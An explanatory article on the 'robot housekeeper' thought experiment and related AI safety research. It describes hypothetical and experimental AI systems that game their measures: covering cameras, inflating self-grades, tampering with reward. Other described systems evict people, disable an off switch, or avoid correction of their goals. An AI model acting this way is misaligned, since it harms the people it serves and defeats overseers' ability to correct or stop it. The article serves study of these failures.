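# The robot housekeeper: how pursuing a stated goal too efficiently leads to harm

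## What happens in the story of the robot housekeeper?

The robot housekeeper is a thought experiment in AI safety, the field that studies how artificial intelligence might do harm and how to prevent it. Someone tells a household robot to keep the house clean. The robot works out that people make the mess, so it carries out the order exactly as given by forcing the family out of the house.

The version with a known author is a short comic by Nicky Case, who makes online explainers and small educational games. Case drew it for the introduction to *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans*, an illustrated web series that began in 2024. A character called Ham the Human orders a robot maid to "keep this house clean". The robot reasons that humans cause the mess, so it must get rid of them, and it throws Ham out of the house. The robot is not malfunctioning, and it has nothing against Ham. In the same introduction,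 Case describes the general worry that an AI system may accomplish its goal in a way that is perfectly logical but that nobody would want.

It is unclear whether Case invented the story, but its central inference is at least ten years older. At a 2014 conference, the entrepreneur Elon Musk imagined a self-improving program for deleting junk e-mail. He suggested that the program might decide to get rid of people, the source of the junk, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (2014). The housekeeper story applies the same reasoning to crumbs. A house-cleaning robot appeared in RedShark News (2017), whose writer thought such a machine could plausibly be built and expected the hard part to be its "sense of perspective". By then, cleaning robots were common examples in writing about AI.

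### Other robots that clean and cook

One of the oldest examples is a vacuum cleaner. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) asked how to judge a machine that vacuums a dirty floor. (They call such a machine an agent, meaning anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them.) One plausible measure is the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. But they note in a footnote that some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score. In a later edition of the chapter, the agent doesn't need to bring in dirt, because it can clean the floor, dump the dirt back on it and clean it again. If the room holds one kilogram of dirt and the robot picks it up eight times, it gets credit for eight kilograms.

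The later edition also offers a fix, which is to reward the agent for having a clean floor. The agent might get one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a deduction for electricity and noise. Dumping dirt then no longer raises the score, but this reward is very close to the goal Case's robot pursues. The textbook's example world has only two squares, nobody lives on them, and in the basic case a clean square stays clean. The highest conceivable score over a lifetime of 1,000 steps is 2,000, and the agent gets near it by sucking up whatever dirt there is. If a family lived there, any square they dirtied would earn no points until the robot cleaned it. The robot could then raise its score either by cleaning up after them faster or by keeping them out of the house.

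In a later example, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes possible accidents involving a fictional office cleaning robot. The example shows that one machine with one job can go wrong in quite different ways. The robot may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. Or, if its designers reward it for an office free of messes, it may disable its own vision so that it finds none, or cover the messes with something it can't see through.

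In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a 2016 article in Scientific American, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook, described a domestic robot that cooks the cat for dinner because it fails to see that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) adds that the owner has asked for a tasty, high-protein meal, has forgotten to buy any meat, and comes home to a hot dinner made from the cat. The robot has delivered exactly what its owner ordered. Russell compares the problem to that of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got real gold, and then could not eat. Russell also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that anyone who relies on a machine they cannot easily interfere with should first make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" matches the purpose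 "which we really desire."

### The stated goal and the intended goal

Wiener's sentence mentions two purposes, and the housekeeper story has both. The stated goal is the instruction, score or reward that a system receives and pursues. For Case's robot, it is "keep this house clean". The intended goal is what the people who give the task want, including everything they would not think to say. Ham wants a clean house and wants to keep living in it. Presumably Ham also wants the furniture intact and the robot quiet at night, and wouldn't expect to have to say so.

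People leave much of what they want unstated, and may not notice until a machine gets it wrong. Amodei and colleagues point out that the office robot should throw out a stray candy wrapper but set aside a stray cellphone, though few people who ask for a tidy office would spell that out. Even a request for a clean floor leaves a choice open. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* compares an agent that does a mediocre job all the time with one that cleans energetically and then takes long breaks. Both can have the same average cleanliness, so the score doesn't show which the owner would prefer. Russell said in an interview with Conn that a request is evidence of what people want, not the final truth about it.

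Researchers call it specification gaming when a system exploits the difference. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define this in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their everyday example is a student who earns marks for homework by copying the right answers from a classmate, but learns nothing. The eviction also fits the definition, because the literal specification was a clean house and Ham wanted a clean house to live in.

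Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the way the task was specified rather than to the robot, and they observe that the same ingenuity produces both good and bad shortcuts. Suppose the housekeeper notices that people bring in dirt and lays a doormat inside the front door. Everybody would call this clever, yet the robot used the same reasoning when it evicted the humans. Both times it traced the mess to them and acted on the cause. The two solutions differ only in whether they fit the intended goal, which the robot was never given.

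Conn notes that an ordinary robot vacuum runs a procedure its designers expect to work most of the time, and has no goal of a clean floor. If a kitten leaves a mess on the carpet, the vacuum will smear it across the living room. This failure involves no gaming, since the floor gets dirtier and no score goes up. The housekeeper is a different kind of machine because it chooses actions that serve a goal.

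### Reward, training and Goodhart's law

Case's robot takes an instruction in English and reasons from it. Many real systems get their goal as a number instead. In reinforcement learning, designers assign a number, called the reward, to what happens when the system acts, and training makes behaviour that earns more reward more likely. Suppose a housekeeper earns one point for every minute in which its camera shows no mess. Early in training it tries many things, and because mopping earns points, it mops more. If one day it locks the door while the family is out and earns points all afternoon, training will strengthen whatever led it to lock the door, even if the robot never reasoned that humans cause mess.

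The robot would earn the same points by putting a towel over its camera. Amodei and colleagues write that, from the agent's side, a loophole of this kind is part of how the environment works, and exploiting it is as valid as any other strategy. They add that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward won't be inclined to give it up. They call this reward hacking. Many papers use that term and specification gaming interchangeably, but writers who separate them use reward hacking more narrowly, for gaming a reward, a test or a grader.

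The designers want a clean house, but they reward the robot for what its camera shows, mostly because the camera is available. Russell and Norvig concede in their footnote that it would be better to measure how clean the floor is, but that weighing the dirt is easier. A robot can only check a room through imperfect sensors, so its designers settle for a proxy it can detect, which usually changes along with what they care about.

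Goodhart's law, from economics, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Amodei and colleagues illustrate it with bleach. A robot that does more cleaning usually uses more cleaning supplies, so a designer might reasonably measure its work by how much bleach it uses. But this correlation holds only when the robot is trying to clean. If the designer rewards it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

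The law applies to cleanliness as well as to bleach, because cleanliness is itself a proxy for a house that is pleasant to live in. In ordinary houses, the two go together fairly well. But a housekeeper that pushes cleanliness to its limit goes beyond the ordinary range and ends up with a spotless house that has nobody in it.

### Is the house actually clean?

An inspector told to check only whether each robot had done its job would still find dirt where the robot covered its camera. The Future of Life Institute (2016), a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, called this "clearly a false success". The robot faked the measure, since its score rose but the house got no cleaner. In the empty house, the inspector would find no dirt, and the score would be accurate. But that robot harmed the family, which the goal left out and the inspector was not told to check.

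| Case | Stated goal | What happens | What the inspector finds | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office robot with its vision off | See no messes | It looks at nothing | A dirty office | Faked measure |
| Vacuum agent | Clean up as much dirt as possible | It dumps the dirt and starts again | A floor no cleaner than after the first pass | Faked measure |
| Office robot and the vase | Clean fast | It goes through the vase | A clean office | Harm to what the goal left out |
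| Domestic cook | Make a high-protein dinner | It cooks the cat | A hot dinner | Harm to what the goal left out |
| Housekeeper | Keep the house clean | It puts the family out | A clean house | Harm to what the goal left out |

A second camera or an inspector who lifts the rug would help against a faked measure, but better measurement would do nothing to prevent the eviction, because even a perfect dirt sensor would show that the robot had done well.

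Researchers have simulated the two failures separately, in grid worlds where a simple agent moves from square to square. In one world from *Parenting* (2019), the agent has to water dry yellow plants, which then turn green. Each plant has a 5% chance of drying out again at every step, so the watering never ends. If the agent steps into a bucket of water, the entire garden looks green. An agent that counts green squares will therefore go to the bucket and leave the plants dry. In another world, the agent has to reach a green goal square with a box in the way. Unlike the first agent, one that takes the fastest route here does achieve its goal, and sooner than a careful agent would, but it pushes the box into a corner from which nothing can retrieve it.

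*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a similar box and scores the agent twice. The agent earns reward only for reaching the goal, which is the stated goal. A second score, called the performance function, takes that reward and subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. This is a fair attempt at writing down the intended goal, including what the researchers describe as implicit safety constraints. Writing such a function is possible for a grid with one box but much harder for a family home.

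The established terms only partly match this division. Amodei and colleagues use "reward hacking" for the office robot shutting off its vision and "negative side effects" for it breaking the vase, and they trace both to a designer who wrote down the wrong objective. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification gaming" for both kinds of case. Their examples include Midas, who got real gold, and a simulated robot hand that hovered between a camera and an object so that a human judge would think it had grasped the object.

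The eviction counts as a side effect if the term covers any damage, done in pursuit of the stated goal, to something the goal does not mention. The term fits the eviction less neatly than it fits the vase, which was merely in the robot's way, because the robot removes the family deliberately, as the source of the dirt. The eviction could also count as reward hacking as Amodei and colleagues define it, since it is an easy solution that formally maximises the objective and "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent".

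The act alone is also not enough to identify which failure has occurred. Suppose Ham's robot earned its reward for a day without complaints about dirt. Putting Ham out would then fake the measure as well, because the complaints would stop whether or not anyone had swept. Amodei and colleagues consider cases like this, where a person is part of the system that produces the reward, particularly worrying because the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

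## How does a goal of cleanliness lead to putting the family out?

Case's robot lists the plans open to it, predicts how clean each would leave the house, and carries out the one it expects to leave the house cleanest. Many chess programs choose their moves in roughly this way. No step takes people into account, so whether the family comes to harm depends on which plans are on the list and how clean they would leave the house.

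### Dirt in, dirt out

The amount of dirt in a house depends on how much comes in and how much the robot takes out. Suppose the family brings in 40 units of dirt a day and the robot can remove 35. The house then gains 5 units a day, or 150 over 30 days. A better cleaning schedule won't help, because the robot is already removing all it can.

If the family leaves, the 40 units stop arriving. The robot clears the backlog of 150 during the fifth day and then has almost nothing to do. A robot that searches only among ways of cleaning will never find a plan that works, but it will find one quickly if it also considers where the dirt comes from.

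The robot could also cut the inflow by laying the doormat. If that caught 10 of the 40 units, the robot could remove the other 30, and the family could go on living there. If the goal were only to stop dirt from piling up, the doormat would be enough. But a robot whose goal is to make the house as clean as possible will choose an empty house over the doormat, because crumbs in an occupied house lie on the floor until the robot gets to them. Even a robot that could remove 400 units a day would put the family out. It would gain very little by doing so, but the procedure picks the top plan however small the margin.

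### Five plans and five robots

A robot can choose the eviction only if it can think of it and bring it about. It has to know that crumbs come from people, and it has to be able to keep a door shut. An ordinary robot vacuum can do neither, which is one reason it is safe to live with. Suppose that a household robot could in principle carry out five plans, again with invented numbers:

| Plan | Cleanliness | Value to the family |
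|---|---|---|
| Wipe whatever is in view | 40 | 40 |
| Clean properly | 70 | 70 |
| Clean properly and discard everything left lying about | 80 | 20 |
| Lock the family out for the day | 95 | −50 |
| Keep the family out for good | 99 | −500 |

The robot compares only the cleanliness figures, which measure its stated goal. It has no access to the value column, which represents the intended goal.

Of five increasingly capable robots, the simplest can manage only the first plan, and each later model can manage one more. The simplest robot wipes what it can see. The second cleans properly, which adds 30 points both to its score and to the value for the family. The third notices that schoolbags, unopened post and half-finished jigsaws make a room untidy, and throws them away. This raises its cleanliness score by another 10 points but reduces the value for the family by 50. The fourth works out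 that the family brings in dirt and locks them out until evening, and the fifth locks them out permanently.

The score was bound to go up, or at least not to fall. A robot with a longer list still has all the old plans on it, so its best option by the score can't be worse than before. The family has no such protection. A new plan may help them, as the doormat would, or ruin them, and the robot chooses without regard to which. (How often the result must be bad in general is a matter for theorems, which a made-up table can't replace.)

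For each of the first two robots, cleanliness equals value to the family, so a buyer who tested them could reasonably conclude that cleanliness measures what the family wants, and order the third model. Krakovna and colleagues similarly point out that when a designer gets a learning algorithm's task slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm may miss that solution and end up closer to what the designer wanted. In the table, the family is best off with the second robot.

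The last step adds 4 points of cleanliness and removes 450 points of value. The robot takes it because the lost value is not part of its comparison. Giving the family's interests a small weight would not be enough to fix this. If the designer adds one tenth of the value column to the score, keeping the family out for good drops to 49, but locking them out for the day scores 90 and comes first, ahead of proper cleaning at 77. Proper cleaning wins only when the weight rises a little above one fifth, and to set that weight the designer would already need to know the value column.

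The fifth robot has made no mistake. Its list is complete, its predictions are correct, and 99 is more than 95. If it had badly underestimated how clean an empty house would be, it might have left the family alone. It has no malice either, because harm to the family doesn't in itself raise its score. It would have no reason to evict a lodger who never made a mess.

### The off switch

Once the robot has put the family out, they will want to turn it off. In Case's sequel, the human has an off switch, which the robot can destroy.

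The robot moves first. If it destroys the switch, it gets +5. If it leaves the switch alone, the human decides what happens next. Switching the robot off gives both of them 0, while letting it carry on gives the human −10. To solve a game like this, one starts at the last move and works backwards. The human will switch the robot off, because 0 is better than −10. The robot can predict this, so it expects 0 from leaving the switch alone and 5 from destroying it, and it destroys the switch. The robot's payoff for being allowed to carry on doesn't affect its choice, because the human would not allow it.

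The robot has no strong aversion to being off, since its payoff for that is 0 rather than a large negative number. The result follows from 5 being greater than 0 and from the human's good judgement. If the human would have left the robot running, the robot would have had less reason to touch the switch.

In Case's version the two sides want different things. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that is trying to get the best result for the human. It can act at once and bypass the human, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. One might expect such a robot to respect the switch. But suppose it is certain that its plan is worth 10 to the family, and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that they will switch it off by mistake. Waiting is then worth 9 and acting at once is worth 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with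 this kind of certainty has a reason to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational. (The answer changes if the robot is unsure what the human wants, which is the idea behind one proposed remedy.)

Overriding a human sometimes seems right. For example, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. A robot housekeeper that is certain a spotless house is best for everyone will treat the parents like that toddler and not let them switch it off.

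The same reasoning applies to goals other than cleaning. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that a chess program whose only purpose is to win has a reason to stay on during the game, since a disabled system makes no further progress towards almost any objective. Stuart Russell's version, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat, is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." If the housekeeper is off, 40 units of dirt come in every day and nobody removes any. The general idea, called instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources. A goal that requires a machine to keep running gives it a reason to resist being switched off, even if nobody has programmed it with a survival instinct.

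The argument assumes that the robot can plan far enough ahead to see that someone may press the switch and what will follow. That takes some understanding of what the switch is, which even a capable system may lack. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models in a text version of a grid world with a tile that interrupts the agent. One model walked straight onto the tile, and its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect. Without that reasoning, the model would have seemed willing to be interrupted.

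The robot's goal also has to stay fixed while people try to stop it. A robot whose goal is to do whatever the family currently asks would count a press of the switch as a new request. Even a fixed goal may give the robot only a temporary reason to resist, since a robot told to mop the kitchen once loses nothing if someone turns it off afterwards. Finally, the robot needs some way to act on the switch or on the people who hold it. It may have a strong reason to destroy the switch but be unable to, for example if the switch is a circuit breaker in a locked cupboard down the street.

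Critics doubt that having a reason to avoid shutdown would make an agent dangerously hard to shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that instrumental convergence supports that conclusion only with substantial extra premises, which still need to be stated precisely and supported. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions whether what holds across most variations of an agent's values tells us much about how that agent will behave. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) notes that agents with different goals may also need different intermediate steps.

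These are good objections to a general forecast, but they apply less to Case's tree, because Case stipulates the missing premises: the robot can destroy the switch, doing so leaves it 5 points better off, and it cares about nothing else. The evidence on whether real systems meet these conditions is not strong. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible". That rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely self-preservation is. It rests on two studies that put models in artificial crises, where the models may have been playing a role.

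### Would a clever robot just rewrite its own score?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that the robot would put the family out. Doing so is hard work, and the family will try to get back in. If the robot wants a high score, it could instead find where the score is kept in its memory, write in the largest number that fits, and sit idle indefinitely, leaving the house filthy and the family still living in it.

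Researchers call this wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) traces the word to experiments in 1954 in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. Wireheading is an extreme way of faking the measure, so the sceptic is predicting that a clever enough robot will fake the measure instead of evicting the family.

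Whether the robot would tamper with its own score depends on how it judges the future. Suppose a bug lets it fix its score at 100 permanently. It can either put the family out, which would bring the house's cleanliness to 99, or rewrite the score and sit idle while the cleanliness falls to 5. If it judges each future by what its score will read, it compares 99 with 100 and rewrites the score. If it judges each future by how clean the house will be, by its current standard, it compares 99 with 5 and puts the family out. It can predict that its future self would be satisfied with a rigged score, but that satisfaction wouldn't make the house any cleaner. Someone who wants to write a novel has the same reason to refuse a pill that would make them feel they had written one.

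Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this reasoning into proofs. Their example is a chess-playing agent that types its moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface also lets it type a command that replaces its goal with one giving full marks to every situation. They compare three designs:

- A "hedonistic" agent rates each future moment by whatever goal it will have at that moment. Once it has replaced its goal, every moment gets the maximum, so no other plan can do better, and it types the command.
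- A "realistic" agent rates the whole future by its present goal and foresees how changing itself would change its later moves. An agent that gets full marks for any move has no reason to play well. The present goal is to win, so the command scores badly and the agent doesn't type it.
- An "ignorant" agent also uses its present goal, but doesn't foresee that changing itself will change what it does later. It is indifferent to the command and may damage itself by accident.

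The proof for the realistic agent starts by supposing that the agent has the best plan by its original goal. If changing itself would lead to worse actions later, any plan that included the change would have a lower value, so the agent would not make it. The resulting agent still acts as well as possible by the original goal, and the same reasoning applies to it at the next step. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that changes itself only when it strictly gains from the change. Everitt and colleagues showed that the result holds without that condition.

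The sceptic is therefore wrong about a housekeeper that plans ahead and judges by its present goal. But an agent that protects its goal from corruption also won't let anyone else correct it, which Everitt and colleagues list as a defect of the realistic design. Suppose Ham shouts through the letterbox that the order was meant to include people living in the house. If the robot accepted this amendment, it would keep a dirtier house from then on. That outcome is worse by its present goal, so the robot has a reason to avoid Ham's explanation, much as it has a reason to avoid the off switch.

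A robot that does rig its score may also be more dangerous than the sceptic assumes. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues describe, it cares only about surviving to keep receiving its maximum score, and could be hard to stop. They add that it might equally well not care whether anyone shuts it down.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a grid world in which an agent may tamper with its reward or avoid having it corrected. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward mistakenly favours rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes a square where the user stands, the user corrects the reward. The agent can also step on special squares that flip the reward for rocks or for diamonds. An agent that simply maximises the reward it will receive uses these squares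 to make sure both are rewarded, then collects both. An agent that plans by its present reward, and foresees how a change would affect its later actions, avoids the special squares, but it also walks around the user and goes on collecting rocks. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from research of this kind that an agent treats the process that sets its goal, including the people who set and enforce it, as one more part of the environment to shape.

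These reassurances about wireheading leave a large gap because they cover only an agent that might change its goal, not one that changes what it perceives. In another version of the grid world, the agent sees only four nearby squares and gets reward for the diamonds that appear in its view of the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, which Everitt and colleagues compare to taping little pictures onto a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

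A housekeeper robot whose goal is to see no mess could therefore plan carefully, keep to its current goal, and still put a towel over its camera, because that is easier than evicting a family. Eviction is more likely than covering the camera when the robot's goal concerns the house itself. Case's robot seems to have such a goal, since it reasons about dirt, but a robot trained on a count of messes in a camera image may not.

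### When training rewards the tampering

A system trained with rewards does not necessarily plan toward a current goal. If tampering earned the most reward, training will make the system more likely to tamper.

Africa and Ting set out when a system should be expected to tamper with the measurement that produces its reward. The system must have a lasting ability to influence that measurement, and tampering must earn more reward than honest work. For their proof, suppose that the highest possible reward at each step is 1, that tampering always earns it, and that honest work earns on average no more than some lower amount, say 0.2. A system that works honestly for one step gives up at least 0.8 on average. It can't make up the loss later, because a system that always tampers also gets the maximum at every later step. So the best policy is to tamper from the start, however much weight the system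 gives to future rewards.

They then tested the idea on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, training each for 500 rounds on a task such as summarising a news story in one sentence. In one version, the model graded its own answer and the grade was its reward. In another, it also graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In a third, it didn't grade itself. When Llama's grades for its summaries were its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed around 0.05. Without self-grading, reward and accuracy were both around 0.20. When the model's grades didn't affect its reward, they still exceeded its accuracy on summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades were the reward. So the models were overconfident to begin with, and control over the reward made them inflate their grades much more.

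This setup made tampering unusually easy because every answer came with a grade, and the model only had to make that grade high. A housekeeper in training would have to happen to find where its score is kept before training could reinforce the discovery. Larger models might also behave differently. Uuk and colleagues describe a rarer and more elaborate case, in which language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks later rewrote their own reward functions in fewer than one in a hundred attempts.

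The smaller experiment is also relevant to the idea of the idle robot in the corner. Llama mostly stopped doing its tasks once it could grade itself, roughly as the sceptic would expect. Mistral also inflated its grades, but it kept getting about three quarters of its arithmetic right.

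## What has been proved about goals that leave things out?

The table of five plans used invented figures, and with different figures the cleanest plan might have suited the family. Researchers have proved theorems about when an incomplete goal must end badly, whatever the figures. The theorems depend on assumptions about the world and about how hard the robot pursues its goal, and some of these assumptions fit a household better than others.

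An earlier, informal version of the idea appears in Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). Russell wrote that when a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He added that the solution may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. If a robot's goal concerns only dirt, nothing in that goal keeps the temperature, the noise or the number of people indoors near normal.

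### Why the robot takes from what the goal omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a model in which the outcome Russell said happens often always happens. They describe the world with L numbers, called attributes. Each attribute measures something people value, and increasing any of them makes people better off. The stated goal includes only J of these, where J is less than L. In a household, L might be 50, including cleanliness, quiet, the family's freedom to come and go, and an intact jigsaw, while J might be 1.

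The robot can't raise every attribute at once, because each one uses up resources such as time, money and space, and the total available is fixed. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. Within these limits, the robot keeps changing the world until its score on the stated goal is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about how it does this.

Their Theorem 1 shows that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the goal doesn't mention is at its minimum.

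The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the world has settled, with the robot's score at its maximum, and the family's freedom, which the goal doesn't mention, is still above its floor. The robot can then reduce that freedom slightly without changing its score. This frees some resources, because freedom takes resources to maintain. The robot can use them for a little more cleanliness, which raises its score. But the score was supposed to be at its maximum, so the world can settle only when the family's freedom is at its floor.

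In this model, the house really does get cleaner, and the harm falls entirely on things the goal omits. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that Theorem 1 doesn't show that the final state is bad. If the worst possible loss of freedom were having to be home by ten o'clock, the family might accept that in return for a spotless house.

### Cleanliness against freedom

A small example shows how bad the exchange can become. Suppose only two things matter, cleanliness *c* and the family's freedom *f*, and the value of a state is *c* + *f*. The limit is e^*c* + e^*f* ≤ 20, where e is about 2.718, so each extra unit of either one uses about 2.7 times as much of the limit as the unit before. The scale is arbitrary, so a freedom of 0 has no special meaning and the score can be negative.

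The best state splits the budget equally, with *c* and *f* both at 2.30 and a value of 4.61. The robot's stated goal, however, is *c* alone. If it starts with both attributes at 1, it has plenty of room, and it can raise cleanliness to 2.85 without touching the family's freedom. The value goes up from 2 to 3.85, and at this point the family would probably recommend the robot to their friends. After that, any further cleanliness has to come out of freedom:

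| Freedom *f* | Highest possible cleanliness *c* | Value *c* + *f* |
|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 2.85 | 3.85 |
| 0 | 2.944 | 2.94 |
| −1 | 2.977 | 1.98 |
| −10 | 2.996 | −7.00 |

Moving from the row with *f* = 0 to the row with *f* = −10 increases cleanliness by about 0.05 and lowers the value from 2.94 to about −7. Taking another ten units of freedom would increase cleanliness by roughly two millionths, and a robot that compares only values of *c* will take them too.

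Theorem 2 generalises this to any level of value, however low. Under a certain condition, if even one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, a robot that pursues the stated goal to the end will bring value down to that level or below. In the example, value can reach −100 only if freedom can fall to about −103.

The condition is roughly that changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Mathematically, for every level of value, the possible states that are at least that good must form a compact set, meaning that the set includes its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity. The example meets this condition because neither *c* nor *f* can go above about 3, and if either falls far enough, the other can't make up for it. The condition tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute is worth less to people or takes more resources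 to get. When it fails, there is some incomplete goal, and some way of pursuing it to the end, for which the value keeps returning to a fixed level or higher.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the pattern with a service that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the value is the sum of the four scores. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible value is 20, with 5 for each. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the goal, since community well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the service pursues this goal, the value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The service ends with about 7.1 on each of the two attributes in its goal and zero on the others, a total of about 14.1, which is a loss but hardly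 a catastrophe. Pushing the other two scores below zero would gain the service nothing, because the squares of negative scores also count toward the limit of 100.

### When the family ends up worse off

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when it is harmful to maximise a simplified stand-in for what people value. Neth finds the condition in Theorem 2 too weak in one way and too strong in another.

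It is too weak because the theorem also needs the floor to be low enough. Suppose the family's freedom can't fall below 0, perhaps because they have a spare key and a patient neighbour. The robot then stops at a value of 2.94. That is worse for a family that started with both attributes at 2, and so with a value of 4, but better for a family that started with both at 1, even though the robot took all the freedom it could. Neth gives a similar example with powers of two, in which the floor keeps the final value slightly above the starting one.

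The condition is too strong because it excludes any scale of value that has a worst possible score. On such a scale, every state within the resource limit scores at least the worst score, and these states extend to infinity because the condition ignores the floors. But having a worst possible score doesn't change what the robot does. Compressing *c* + *f* into a scale from 0 to 1 would preserve the ranking of states, and the robot would still give up large amounts of freedom for tiny gains in cleanliness.

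Neth suggests a condition, Actual Balance, that is much easier to check for a household. It requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. The family has some freedom now, and would presumably prefer the house as it is to any house, however clean, in which they had none. If so, Theorem 1 implies that a robot that pursues cleanliness as far as it can will leave them worse off than before.

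This still assumes that freedom and cleanliness compete. In the proof, the robot gains by reducing freedom only because doing so frees resources it can spend on cleaning. The argument therefore applies to a family that brings in crumbs, but not to a lodger who never makes a mess, unless the robot has another use for the lodger's room. The model also assumes that everything people value draws on the same budget, which is too sweeping for a real house, where playing the piano doesn't make the floor any dirtier. A resourceful enough robot might still find a trade-off, though, such as selling the piano to buy a better mop.

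Competition alone is not enough to cause harm, either. In another of Neth's examples, two attributes share a budget of 5, and people value one twice as highly as the other, however much of it they already have. Pursuing a goal that mentions only the more valuable attribute will drive the other to its minimum, which is what people want. If a family always preferred one more unit of cleanliness to the unit of freedom it displaced, the housekeeper would be right to put them out of the house.

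### Goals that mention everything and still go wrong

Neth also objects that the model covers only goals that omit attributes entirely, which he calls subset proxies. A goal might instead include everything people care about but weigh it wrongly, or track something merely correlated with what they care about, like the bleach that stood in for cleaning. He still thinks subset proxies are worth studying, since designers often leave things out because they can't measure them. He also notes that Theorem 1 can handle correlated goals, because its proof only requires that the stated goal, rather than the true value, rise with the attributes the goal mentions.

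In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study goals that give attributes the wrong weights. In one of their models, the agent cares about every attribute that people care about, always prefers more of each, and can differ from people only in how much of one it would give up for another. Such an agent will at least end up at or close to a state where nothing can improve unless something else gets worse, but some of these states are awful. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the possible states are bounded, any state of this kind can result from some goal that includes all the right attributes. In their example, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. If it trades one for the other at the wrong rate, it spends its budget on as many cheap meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

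The housekeeper example shows how wrong the weights have to be. If the stated goal is *c* plus one tenth of *f*, the robot stops at a freedom of 0.60, and the value is 3.50 out of a possible 4.61. With a weight of one hundredth, freedom falls to −1.62 and the value to 1.37. To get all the way down to −10, the weight has to be about two millionths. So mentioning freedom at all makes a great difference here. (In the table of five plans, a weight of one tenth didn't save the family from a day outside, because that robot had to choose between whole plans and couldn't stop partway.)

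Cross and colleagues also have a model without attributes, in which the stated goal may be wrong in any way, provided it isn't wrong too often. They measure how hard the agent pursues this goal by its optimising power, *k*. The agent starts with a probability for each outcome and shifts these probabilities unless *k* is 0. As *k* increases, the expected score by the agent's goal never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability moves to outcomes that score at or near the top.

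One optimiser that fits this definition uses the Boltzmann formula:

new probability of *x* = *p*(*x*) · e^(*k* · *g*(*x*)) ÷ the sum of *p*(*y*) · e^(*k* · *g*(*y*)) over all outcomes *y*

Here *p*(*x*) is the starting probability of an outcome and *g*(*x*) is the agent's score for it. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If two outcomes start equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, the higher-scoring one becomes 1.6 times as likely as the other when *k* is 5, and about 150 times as likely when *k* is 50.

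In their example, two trains are approaching a railway junction and an agent controls two switches. People would like both trains to go straight on. A needless turn slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Outcome | Value to people | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

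The agent's scores are right for three outcomes out of four. If all four start out equally likely, the Boltzmann formula gives these results:

| Optimising power *k* | Chance of a crash | Expected score by the agent's goal | Expected value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

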